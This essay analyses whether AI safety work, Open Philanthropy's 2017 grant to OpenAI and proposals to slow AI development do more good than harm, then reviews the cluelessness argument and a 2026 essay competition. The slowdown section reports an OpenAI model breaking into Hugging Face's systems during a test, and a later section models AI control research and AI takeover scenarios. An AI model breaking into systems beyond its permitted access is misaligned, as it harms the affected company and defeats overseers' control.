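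Ngo, too, writes that he cannot reliably do the kind of reasoning needed to judge whether faster AI has been bad for the world. He is more confident that researchers persuaded themselves of whatever suited their careers. But when a reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's most pessimistic thinkers, had praised an early paper on the method, Ngo said that this moved him a little towards seeing the research as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

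ChatGPT showed that the harm was real and larger than Christiano had expected, but not that it exceeded the benefit. In 2017, when the harm depended on a product that nobody had built, it would have been too pessimistic to give the work nearly even odds of helping or harming. Those odds are now reasonable for a donor who finds both Marks and Ngo credible, although Christiano still thought in 2023 that the work had been valuable.

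### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit research group about a year old. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from what OpenAI did with the money.

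The funder considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading organisations openly trying to build transformative AI. It thought that if they succeeded within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research and analysis of future policy problems. The funder also hoped its involvement would make safety work more respectable and create careers for people who wanted to do it.

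Open Philanthropy was unsure whether OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely would reduce the risks or increase them. It thought wide distribution could increase them if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. It funded OpenAI anyway, partly because OpenAI's more recent statements had come closer to its own view, and partly because it expected the remaining differences to produce useful discussion.

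It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties don't show that the decision was wrong, but in such circumstances Zhang would expect each uncertain judgement to lean the same way.

The earliest criticism was about reputation. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, the company must have been getting something else from the deal. He thought this was the approval of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. The funder was publicly backing OpenAI as a safety project, with a grant that by his count exceeded all its other AI safety grants combined. If he was right, the grant could have helped OpenAI recruit people who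 would otherwise have avoided a company racing to build AGI.

Others worried about the money itself. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky was virtually certain that OpenAI, whose original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, would have started without the grant. The commenter thought that without the $30 million, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, so it would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. If so, the grant may have slightly delayed OpenAI's move toward commercial work.

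A second commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. For a group with no other money, thirty extra draws give about a 26% chance of at least one success. For a group that can already afford 100 draws, they raise the chance from about 63% to 73%. For one with $1 billion, they add almost nothing. The first commenter rejected the comparison because investors in such companies often pay for a good story and smaller signs of progress. Even if the comparison holds, the harm done by the money depends on how much of the pledged billion OpenAI could actually have spent.

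There is much less public evidence about the benefit. After Elon Musk had left OpenAI's board, a funding announcement listed Karnofsky as one of its four members. The commenter who defended the grant said that Karnofsky had made room for concerns about safety and governance and had encouraged the leadership to spend time on them. But the commenter was unsure what it was legal to share, and added that it is hard to establish what any board member changed. The commenter also described the seat as a routine courtesy to a large early donor, and said that Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, had offered it without any pressure. This account answers Hoffman's suspicion about the price, but it also suggests that the seat might not have carried much power.

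Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. This is some evidence that board seats gave outsiders less control over the company than the funder had hoped in 2017, but it is little help in judging what Karnofsky achieved earlier, when the company was smaller.

The funder had predicted that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, and it did. Supporters can therefore argue that a place on the board was worth far more than $30 million, while critics can argue that the funder endorsed the company that started a commercial race. OpenAI's importance makes the grant's effect larger, whether that effect was good or bad.

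A later argument about the funder's record has the same limit. Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) charged that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI too late and thought disaster too unlikely, and that these beliefs controlled funding. A researcher who had once worked at an institute funded by Open Philanthropy replied that the funder had taken the chance of AGI within two decades seriously when almost nobody else did, which "looks like a great call in hindsight". The researcher may well be right about the early bet on AI as a field, but individual grants could still have done harm.

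Karnofsky has said that faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but that this is not the only consideration. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said its decision on renewing support for OpenAI would depend on whether OpenAI had become a significant positive force for reducing AI risks, or whether the partnership was helping it become one. Those were the right questions, and a detailed public answer would be better evidence than anything critics or supporters have produced since.

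The description "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive" fits this grant better than it fits the research on human feedback. The money probably changed little, because OpenAI had other sources. Karnofsky's influence and the funder's endorsement push in opposite directions, and outsiders can't measure either. The net effect was most plausibly small, and whether it was positive or negative is unknown. Blaming the grant for OpenAI's existence almost certainly overstates its effect.

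### Slowing AI development

A slowdown in AI development would give safety researchers more time to learn how to control powerful systems, and the rest of society more time to strengthen its defences. Its possible harms depend mostly on who slows down.

The argument became much more prominent in July 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test. The blogger Scott Alexander, who collected reactions in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, favoured a coordinated slowdown but thought that one company stopping alone would achieve little. He estimated that if any single company stopped, AI progress would slow by less than 10%. If powerful AI were otherwise three years away, a 10% slowdown would delay it by about four months.

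Even that assumes the company's staff and computers stay idle. Alexander thought it more likely that the researchers would move to rivals and that cloud providers would sell the computing power to someone else. The leading project might then have more researchers and computing power than before, so AI would arrive sooner. The company most concerned about safety would also lose its influence on governments, and its collapse would discourage others from listening to warnings.

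Restraint by a single company has had one small test. Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, in 2022, which Ngo considers to its credit, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and the AI race began. ChatGPT's launch showed how little delay one company's restraint can achieve, though not whether Anthropic's choice did harm.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, distinguishes several broader plans. Each has a different way of going wrong.

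| Who slows down | How it could help | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company, during a lead of one to six months | Some last-minute safety research | The work is rushed, and rivals catch up |
| One country, which also sabotages its rival | It may gain enough time for careful work | The sabotage leads to war |
| All leading countries, which then advance slowly | They take as long as they need, with AI helping the research | One cheats in secret, or whoever runs the scheme gains too much power |
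| All leading countries, which stop | No new systems add to the danger | The same dangers, and safety research has to rely on people alone |

Advocates of a slowdown have tried to avoid the risks in the first two rows. Protesters who marched on AI companies in 2026 asked chief executives to promise to stop if everyone else did. A company that makes this promise does not fall behind its rivals if they refuse. This removes the main way the project could do harm, but the promise has no benefit unless the rivals accept. Alexander preferred that governments lead a slowdown, but he thought companies should say openly that they would join one, even at the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

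The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, took a similar approach. More than 1,000 people at leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, signed after the letter appeared. Altman had not signed when Alexander wrote, but OpenAI's official account appeared to endorse the letter.

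Shakeel Hashim, who edits the AI publication Transformer, saw the letter, which does not ask anyone to stop, as a way for American companies to learn that their rivals would also accept limits. He considered China the harder problem, because America would lose its lead by slowing down alone, without preventing the danger. He thought the signatories wanted work on a treaty, talks with China, and technology that lets each side check whether the other is keeping its word. Such technology does not slow AI until governments decide to use it, so a failed attempt would mostly waste money. Muehlhauser had made the same distinction in 2023, prioritizing the ability to slow AI later over slowing it immediately.

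People who want a slowdown disagree about when it should happen. One argument from 2023 was to wait until AI could help with alignment research, because six months would then achieve far more than six months spent earlier. The researcher Carl Shulman has added that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, could use up the willingness to pause later, when it matters most. Alexander thought the right time had arrived. He argued that AI will always be more helpful in another year, so the same reasoning would always justify waiting longer, and that countries that start negotiating only when the danger is obvious will finish too late.

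Some proposals aim to be useful whether or not a slowdown turns out to be wise. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes 23 "low-regret" ideas from the think tank IFP for dealing with AI that automates AI research. The ideas are meant to give governments more options, including moving computing power and talent from developing stronger models to using existing ones. Less money for new models would slow frontier AI development, but wider use of AI would also bring companies more income to spend on the next models. The direction of a policy's effect can therefore be uncertain even when the policy is intended to be low-regret.

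By November 2026 the dispute had moved from whether to slow down to who would write the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. One such wait, 9 to 13 weeks, is about as long as the time Habryka thought had been lost because of ChatGPT.

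In December, Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape regulation to suit themselves. This is a different harm from losing a lead to China. Large companies can afford evaluators and delays that might ruin a small one, so the rules could leave fewer companies in control of advanced AI even if they made each model safer. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but their support doesn't resolve Sacks's objection, because they also run large AI developers. Limiting the rules to the most powerful models and having someone other than the leading companies enforce them would address it better.

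None of this settled whether a slowdown would help or harm. The Hugging Face incident made the danger easier to believe and a slowdown easier to propose, but it did not show what rivals would do if one company or country held back. Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after the incident, but did not make clear whether he meant one model or all of them. Nearly even odds of help and harm are about right for a company that stops alone, and may be too optimistic. They are too pessimistic for work on verification, which does little damage if nobody uses it. Amodei's plan lies between the two, and whether it helps depends on whether other countries would match the delays and whether smaller companies could survive the rules.

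## The argument that the sign cannot be known

Better evidence could in principle settle the disputes over human feedback, the OpenAI grant and a slowdown. But some philosophers argue that nobody today can have a justified view on whether a project makes the whole future better or worse, however carefully they study the project itself. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, has applied this argument to AI safety.

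### A value near zero and an unknown value

Muehlhauser's phrase "nearly as likely to be net-negative as net-positive" fits two situations. A donor might have a single set of probabilities that puts a project's expected value close to zero. Or the evidence might be consistent with many sets of probabilities, which give the project an imprecise expected value, for example a range from 2 units worse than doing nothing to 5 units better. If the donor has no good reason to favour any part of that range, philosophers call the donor clueless, which means having no justified view on which of two actions has better total consequences.

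A project with an expected value of zero differs from one whose expected value could be positive or negative. Suppose someone promises to add 1 unit of good if the project goes ahead. If the expected value was exactly zero, the bonus makes the project worth funding. If it was anywhere from −2 to +5, the range becomes −1 to +6, and the donor still cannot tell whether the project would do more good than harm.

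The midpoint of the range, 1.5, is a reason to fund the project only if both ends deserve equal weight, and the donor has no evidence for that or any other weighting. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a companion essay to DiGiovanni's argument, suggests that people may have no reason to consider most projects good, bad or "precisely neutral" for the far future. Cluelessness differs from the ambiguity aversion that Duffy modelled because it counts neither for nor against a project.

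Philosophers who use such ranges often combine them with the maximality rule. Under this rule, one action is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every set of probabilities that fits the evidence. If the ranking differs between sets, neither action is better and the donor may choose either.

Two projects can sometimes be compared even when their ranges overlap. Suppose the first project is worth between −2 and +5 units, depending on which set of probabilities is right, and a second is worth exactly 1 unit less under every set. The second project's range is then −3 to +4. The two ranges mostly overlap, but the first project is better under every set. A donor may therefore be able to rank two AI projects without knowing whether either is better than doing nothing.

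### From Lenman to Mogensen

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that consequentialism, which judges acts by their consequences, can't guide anyone, because people know almost none of the consequences of their acts. One reply, *Clues for consequentialists*, used statistical theory to argue that Lenman was too pessimistic, since some patterns of action tend to turn out better than others. A forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and cluelessness*, answered that consequences would matter even if nobody could track them.

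Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes a harmless form of the problem from a serious one. Her example of the harmless form is helping an old lady across the road. The helper gets home slightly later and slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost always means a different child is conceived. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping.

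These effects are unlikely to actually cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit, the total ends up about 80 units from zero on average, which could easily outweigh the benefit to the old lady. But the effects do cancel out in the donor's expectations. The different child might do great good or great harm, and there is no reason to think that either is more likely if the donor helps than if the donor walks past. The two possibilities therefore get equal probability, and the expected value depends only on foreseeable effects.

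Lenman objected that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. The principle can give inconsistent probabilities. Someone who doesn't know a book's colour could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or one tenth, because there are ten possible colours. Greaves still thought the principle sound enough for cases like the old lady's.

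The serious form of the problem arises when there are specific reasons to expect good effects and different, equally specific reasons to expect bad ones. Saving children from malaria might increase the population, which could speed up economic growth but could also damage the environment or destabilise governments. These effects are not symmetrical, so symmetry gives no reason to think they cancel out.

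*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019, published in *The Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021) applied the maximality rule to such cases and concluded that many of effective altruism's priority rankings conflict with apparently reasonable assumptions about how to act under uncertainty. Its main example compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues 2025) later added invented numbers to this example, valuing the future at 50 units if natural resources last and −100 if they run out.

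| Donation | Direct benefit | Chance that resources run out | Total expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 30% to 80% | −60 to 15 |
| Granting a wish | 1 | 30% | 6 |

The nets are better if the chance of running out is below 36% and worse if it is above that. Because the evidence allows for probabilities on either side of 36%, the maximality rule permits either donation, even though the direct benefit of the nets is ten times as large. Few effective altruists would accept that conclusion, but longtermists use the same kind of calculation when they say that effects on the far future outweigh everything else.

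Mogensen's argument mostly concerns effects that people can name. A forum post, *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal*, objected that he understated the uncertainty by leaving out important considerations that nobody has discovered. DiGiovanni based his argument on these undiscovered considerations.

### The unawareness argument

Unawareness means being unable to conceive of some possible outcomes, or conceiving of them only coarsely. DiGiovanni restated his argument as three premises in *Cluelessness* (June 2026).

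- **Normative:** To justify preferring one action for its total consequences, people must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value. A rule of thumb in its favour is not enough.
- **Conceptual:** If people understand the possible consequences too coarsely, they have no such grounds. They should not use a precise expected value, and they should not force themselves to make a best guess.
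- **Empirical:** Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody can justify preferring any action to any other on the grounds that it makes the world as a whole better. When asked about exceptions, DiGiovanni said there are probably none today, though much more evidence and better theories might create some. People still have reasons to be honest and compassionate that don't depend on how the far future turns out, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters.

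The argument depends mostly on its empirical premise, and DiGiovanni gives two reasons for it. The first is that even the outcomes people discuss are vague. "Misaligned AI takes over" could mean that the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, or that it leaves humanity 1% of the accessible universe. Someone could weight these possibilities 80–20 or 20–80 without contradicting any evidence, and the two weightings give the outcome very different values. Dividing the outcomes more finely helps only up to a point, because each finer category still contains possibilities that nobody has described.

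DiGiovanni also argues from possibilities nobody has thought of. Effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project, so there are probably more to come. The known considerations may also be a biased sample. People who like to act may notice benefits more readily, people who fear blame may notice harms, and ideas spread quickly through a small community. He doesn't claim to know which bias is stronger, so he can't correct for them.

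Greaves and MacAskill, in their case for longtermism, saw no special problem in unawareness, since people facing ordinary uncertainty also lack information and can still weigh possibilities against one another. DiGiovanni replied that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the possibilities exactly. That difference is real but one of degree, because malaria researchers can't list every way a net might affect a village either, and they have still learned a lot about whether nets save lives.

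### An AI safety project whose sign changes

DiGiovanni (2025) used AI control as a worked example in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. AI control is research on how to stop AI systems from doing serious damage even if their goals conflict with their users' goals. DiGiovanni divided the long-run future into four outcomes and gave each a range of values on an arbitrary scale.

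| Outcome | Value | Change in probability from the research |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take power from humans and settle space | 0 to 1 | −2 to +1 percentage points |
| Relatively benevolent humans settle space | 0.2 to 2 | −0.5 to +1 points |
| Relatively malevolent humans settle space | −0.5 to 0.1 | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero |
| Anything else | −0.2 to 1.5 | −2.1 to +2.6 points |

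Control research might raise the chance of a takeover by making companies complacent or by speeding up AI development. It might also intensify a race that ends in a war with new weapons. The project's value is the sum of each change in probability multiplied by the value of that outcome. In one favourable combination, the research lowers the chance of a takeover by 2 points. The chance of benevolent human rule rises by 1 point, the chance of malevolent human rule by 0.1 points and the chance of everything else by 0.9 points. With suitable values for each outcome, the total is

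*−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058*

DiGiovanni then reduced the value of benevolent human rule from 2 to 0.2, still within its range, and the total became −0.0122. He gave two more pairs of calculations in which the total also changes sign.

| Uncertain point | Favourable assumption | Total | Unfavourable assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of benevolent human rule | 2 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
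| Effect on the chance of a takeover | Falls by 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Rises by 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| What happens instead of a takeover | Always benevolent human rule | +0.0010 | Benevolent human rule a fifth of the time, otherwise something else | −0.0003 |

In the first pair, the research has the effect its funders want on the chance of a takeover, but it does good overall only if benevolent human rule is worth more than 1.42, about twice the 0.7 assigned to a takeover. Many readers will find 0.7 a strangely high value for an AI takeover. DiGiovanni's reason for it is that nobody knows how humans and AI systems would differ in how carefully they reflect on their values or how well they cooperate.

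Rejecting that comparison does not settle whether the project helps or harms. In the second pair, a takeover is worth nothing and benevolent human rule is worth 0.6, but the sign changes with the research's effect on the chance of a takeover. In the third pair, the research lowers that chance, but four-fifths of the averted takeovers lead to something worse. Someone who thinks a takeover is the worst of the four outcomes, and is sure that control research makes one less likely, would conclude that the research has positive value unless it also shifted enough probability from better to worse outcomes among the other three.

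DiGiovanni acknowledges that he made up the exact numbers and argues that narrower ranges would be even more arbitrary. That is a fair answer to anyone who replaces his range with a single number, but his calculation can't show that the ranges have to be so wide. With ranges this wide, the estimated effect of almost any project would run from negative to positive. Greaves and MacAskill, by contrast, wrote that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks this greatly understates the ways such work can backfire, and neither side has a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

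The maximality rule has odd consequences for a cautious funder. A project certain to do 1 unit of good is better than doing nothing, but not better than the project with a range of −2 to +5, because the doubtful project does more under some probabilities. A funder who considers only total consequences therefore has no reason to prefer the safe project. Talking another funder out of the doubtful project is no safer than funding it, since dissuading them has an effect of between −5 and +2. Even if the conversation did 1 unit of good in some other way, the total would range from −4 to +3.

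### Objections and replies

The most common objection to the empirical premise is that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out in expectation, so donors can rely on the effects they can estimate. MacAskill has said this about changes in who gets born, which are the harmless kind of case Greaves described. DiGiovanni answers that the harms and benefits can't cancel exactly in general, because each discovery would upset the balance. If donors learn that campaigning for the welfare of digital minds could help a hostile AI win public sympathy, they should presumably change their expectations about harms they haven't yet discovered, but it is unclear by how much. A reader, Robi Rahman, replied that such a discovery is useful information, so donors should update their estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni said that the information points in several directions and nobody knows how to combine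 it.

DiGiovanni is right that exact cancellation is implausible, but a donor may be able to conclude that a project does good without it. Suppose the project's known effects are worth 1.5 units. If its unknown effects could add or subtract up to 3.5 units, the total is between −2 and +5, and the project could do harm or good. If they could add or subtract only 1 unit, the total is between 0.5 and 2.5, and the project does good. The disagreement is therefore about how large the unknown effects are compared with the known ones. The history of reversals is evidence that they are large, though people who write about reversals are likely to remember them better than the considerations that changed nothing.

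Gregory Lewis disputes the conceptual premise. He argues that people's best guesses are better than chance, because forecasters beat chance on hard questions about world politics and judging which actions help is a similar task. If the possible good and harm are equally large, even a small advantage over chance makes the expected value positive. A donor who is right about the sign of a project 55% of the time gains, on average, 0.10 units for every unit at stake. Lewis and Carl Shulman also think that people make better decisions in practice when they use precise probabilities.

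DiGiovanni replies that forecasters learn from questions that resolve within a few years, while nobody has checked a guess about the total consequences of an action. Such guesses might be worse than chance if the ideas that occur to people are biased. If they could be right anywhere from 45% to 55% of the time, the expected gain ranges from −0.10 to +0.10, and the donor again cannot tell whether it is positive or negative. He adds that the practical argument is circular, because judging which decisions are better requires probabilities.

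Lewis's argument is stronger for some parts of an AI project than for others. Forecasters could plausibly predict whether a law will pass, whether companies will move abroad or whether a safety test will be widely adopted, and later check their predictions. Funders could then narrow the range for those effects. But a record of good forecasts about legislation would provide very little evidence about whether humans or AI systems would make better use of distant galaxies, which is one of the inputs that reverse the sign in DiGiovanni's example.

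Another objection is that someone who refuses to compare options can be exploited. Suppose a donor is about to fund the project with the bonus, worth −1 to +6. The donor can't say that this is better than doing nothing, so they might agree to drop it. They also can't say that doing nothing is better than the original project, worth −2 to +5, so they might then agree to fund that. The maximality rule allows both trades, but together they leave the donor 1 unit worse off for certain. This could not happen to a donor who had a precise value for every option and always followed it.

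DiGiovanni answers that the objection assumes each choice must ignore earlier ones. A donor who remembers giving up the better version can refuse the worse one. He also argues that avoiding exploitation is unrelated to whether the project does good. A value of either +3 or −1 would protect the donor from this trap, but the donor would fund the project at +3 and reject it at −1. The same reply applies to the objection that people have to choose something, because having to choose doesn't give them a reason to think their choice will do more good.

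The most damaging objection is that the argument proves too much. Ngo pointed out that people are also unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet nobody considers them clueless about those decisions. Others say that some actions are so obviously better for the world that any argument against this must contain a mistake, even if nobody can find it. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a forum post from August 2026, compares the argument to radical scepticism about the external world. If people could believe only what they could prove to a determined sceptic, they would have to give up almost all their beliefs.

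DiGiovanni's defence is that people can trust their intuitive comparisons only when they understand the relevant mechanisms well and have a consistent record of success in similar cases. A comparison fails when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A doctor choosing between two treatments meets this standard if the goal is the patient's health, but not if the goal is the total good of the universe, since curing the patient has unpredictable effects on the far future. DiGiovanni accepts this, and thinks nobody can judge by intuition which action has better total consequences, because the answer depends on an enormous number of effects.

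The threshold explains why ordinary medicine can succeed, but the view still has the strange implication that nobody can say preventing a massacre makes the world as a whole better in expectation, even if compassion gives everyone a reason to prevent it. Anyone who is more confident that preventing the massacre makes the world better in expectation than that all three premises are true has good reason to reject one of the premises. This doesn't show which premise is wrong, and it helps much less with AI policy, where hardly any judgment is as obvious.

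### The 2026 essay competition

In June 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum invited critiques of the argument. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered $7,000 in prizes for essays and comments, plus up to $50,000 for an original solution or a decisive critique. The forum published selected essays during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), from 17 to 23 August.

According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the competition received 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton. Clifton and DiGiovanni had written the paper on bracketing with Kollin. The judges saw some promise in the winning essays but said that their minds had not significantly changed. They did not award the large prize, which remains open. Their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because one judge had written it and another had helped to develop it. Mogensen is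 more independent, since he had argued that some actions are obviously better than others.

In an essay that won the first prize of $2,500, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities but argues that they still rule out many actions. Suppose one policy does 10 units of good if rival countries cooperate and none otherwise, a second does the reverse, and a third always does 1 unit. If the chance of cooperation could be anything from 1% to 99%, the maximality rule doesn't rule out the third policy in favour of either of the others, because each of them might have an expected value of only 0.1 units.

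But the third policy is never the best. Whatever the chance of cooperation, one of the other two is worth at least 5. Tossing a coin to choose between those two is worth exactly 5 under every set of probabilities, so it is better than the third policy even by the maximality rule. Thornley concluded that people should avoid any action that is not the best under any admissible set of probabilities, and should choose one that is uniquely the best under some set.

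Thornley's rule works less well when projects can backfire. Suppose each of the first two policies does 10 units of harm when it fails. The coin toss then has an expected value of zero, and if the chance of cooperation is 50%, the small but certain benefit is best. The rule therefore permits all three policies. It also permits both funding and not funding the project with a range of −2 to +5, since each is best under some probabilities.

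Clifton called Thornley's argument "really neat" but thought that being best under one set of probabilities was very weak support for an action. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set and a terrible one under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. He also doubted whether people could tell in practice which actions pass the test.

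Magnus Vinding shared second place, winning $1,500, with *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*. He had entered under a pseudonym because he knew the judges. Vinding objected to how abruptly the maximality rule changes its verdict. If a project's range is −0.001 to +1,000,000, the rule has no preference between the project and doing nothing. If a trivial piece of evidence moves the lower end to +0.001, the rule suddenly favours the project completely. He proposed that one action can be better than another to some degree. One simple way to score a project against doing nothing, when its range includes zero, is

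*score = midpoint of the range ÷ half its width*

A score of 1 means that the project is better under every set of probabilities, and −1 means that it is worse under every set. The range from −2 to +5 has a midpoint of 1.5 and a half-width of 3.5, so the score is 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. The donor has some reason to fund the project, but far from a conclusive one.

The score depends only on the ends of the range, which are the parts people know least about. If the lower end were −5 instead of −2, the score would be 0, and at −6 it would be about −0.09. Vinding accepted that the ends are vague and answered that the score should then be vague too. He added that he was defending graded judgements in general and was not committed to this formula. DiGiovanni replied that for real projects he saw no reason to think the upper end is further from zero than the lower one, so even the sign of the score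 is unknown. Clifton noticed a technical problem with the formula for comparing two actions, which is that adding the same unrelated consequences to both can reverse the result.

Vinding's criticism of the maximality rule is convincing, because a single extreme set of probabilities shouldn't cancel a strong case built on all the others. But his alternative can only help a donor who has some idea of how far the range extends in each direction, which is much of what people disagree about in AI policy.

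### Setting aside the effects nobody can weigh

The other winner of $1,500, who wrote as Impartial Partially, defended a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one can't weigh and choosing based on the rest. Bracketing appeals to common sense, but it needs a rule for deciding what to set aside, because otherwise donors could keep whichever effects suited them.

Kollin and colleagues developed two rules. Under bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each affected person separately, sets aside everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. In their malaria example, the donor sets aside future generations, which leaves 10 units for the child saved by the nets and 1 unit for the child whose wish comes true, so the donor chooses the nets. Under top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom one option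 is clearly better when their gains and losses are combined.

Bottom-up and top-down bracketing can rank projects differently. Suppose one project gives Ann 1 unit of good. Another gives 5 units to either Ben or Cat and takes 2 units from the other, and nobody has any idea which of them will gain. Bottom-up bracketing excludes Ben and Cat, because it is unclear whether the second project helps or harms each of them, and so favours the first project. Top-down bracketing counts all three people together and favours the second project, which does 3 units of good in total whoever gains.

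Kollin and colleagues preferred the top-down rule because it avoids options that are worse in total whatever happens. Impartial Partially argued for the bottom-up rule on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a complaint if she loses her unit, while neither Ben nor Cat has a clear complaint against either project. The essay moved DiGiovanni towards the bottom-up rule, although he had co-written the paper that rejected it. The example is still a serious problem for that rule, because a charity that made thousands of such choices would predictably leave people worse off in total.

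### What follows for malaria nets

The unawareness argument does not by itself give donors a reason to stop funding AI safety and buy malaria nets instead, though it is sometimes read that way. Saving a child also affects population, politics and technology, so a donor who cares equally about everyone who will ever live has no more justification for preferring nets to doing nothing than for preferring AI research to doing nothing. The argument does not weaken GiveWell's evidence that its programmes save lives, but that evidence covers only a small part of the total consequences.

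Two of the winning proposals do little to restore the usual ranking of charities. In the malaria example of Kollin and colleagues, the nets are better than the wish under some probabilities and worse under others, so Thornley's rule permits either donation. Vinding's formula for comparing two actions gives the nets a score of about −0.76, which favours granting the wish, but the numbers behind that result are invented, and different ones would reverse it. If the nets' long-run effects were equally likely to be good or bad by up to 1,000 units, their direct benefit of 10 units would give them a score of 0.01 compared with doing nothing, putting them barely ahead.

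Bracketing favours the nets in this example, and Kollin and colleagues concluded that it supports near-term charities over longtermist ones in general. DiGiovanni has since become more doubtful. Donating to the Against Malaria Foundation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and if the donor can't set those people aside individually, the problem of weighing them returns. How many people remain to be weighed depends partly on whether someone who would never be born under one option can be better or worse off under the other, which philosophers dispute.

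A donor can also care more about people alive today, or believe that they have a special duty to help those in clear need. DiGiovanni's argument doesn't apply to such a donor, because it concerns only values that extend to the far future. This is probably the simplest defence of malaria nets, but it means giving up the strict impartiality that many effective altruists started with.

For everyone else, the best use of money depends on which step of the argument fails. If donors may ignore effects that nobody can weigh, near-term charities look best. If they should instead make a best guess about every effect, they should look for the projects that do best after counting as many remote effects as possible, and these may well include work on AI. Donors who accept the first two premises might still hope that the third does not apply to saving money or building capacity, though DiGiovanni thinks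 that these options also have effects too uncertain to weigh.

Bracketing doesn't necessarily exclude AI safety either, because an AI catastrophe could kill people who are alive now. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $100 of AI safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, that saves an expected 0.008 lives, about a third of the 0.025 they assume for nets. They put the risk this century at 0.1%, but if it were 1%, the AI work would save 0.08 lives, about three times as many as the nets. This calculation assumes that the work makes people alive today safer. If nobody can say whether it does, as in the second pair of DiGiovanni's calculations, bracketing sets those people aside as well, leaving no known benefit to count.

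## Research and training as the answer to an unknown sign

Because AI projects might help or harm, Muehlhauser funded research and training instead. A funder can learn from research which projects to avoid, but training supplies more people to carry out projects, including harmful ones. Doubt about whether direct work helps is therefore a much stronger reason to fund research than to fund training.

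### What a study is worth when the odds are even

Suppose a project is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. Funding it now is worth nothing in expectation. But suppose a study can find out which it will do, and gets the answer right 80% of the time. Half the time the study will favour the project, and the project then has an 80% chance of being good. A funder who goes ahead only in those cases can expect

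*0.5 × (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100) = 30*

These 30 units are the study's value of information, the amount by which learning something first is expected to improve a later decision. The whole gain comes from stopping the project in most of the cases where it would do harm.

A study like this is worth most when the funder's starting odds are exactly even. The table below varies those odds and holds the study and the stakes fixed.

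| Chance that the project does good | Value of funding it now | Value of studying it first | Chance of still being able to act at which waiting breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 30 | 0% |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 70% | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| 80% | 60 | 60 | 100% |

A funder at 80% gains nothing from the study, even if it is free, because a bad result would only bring the odds back to even. A funder at 50% loses nothing by waiting, since acting now has an expected value of zero. Muehlhauser's "nearly as likely" would put him near the top of the table, where paying for research makes the most sense.

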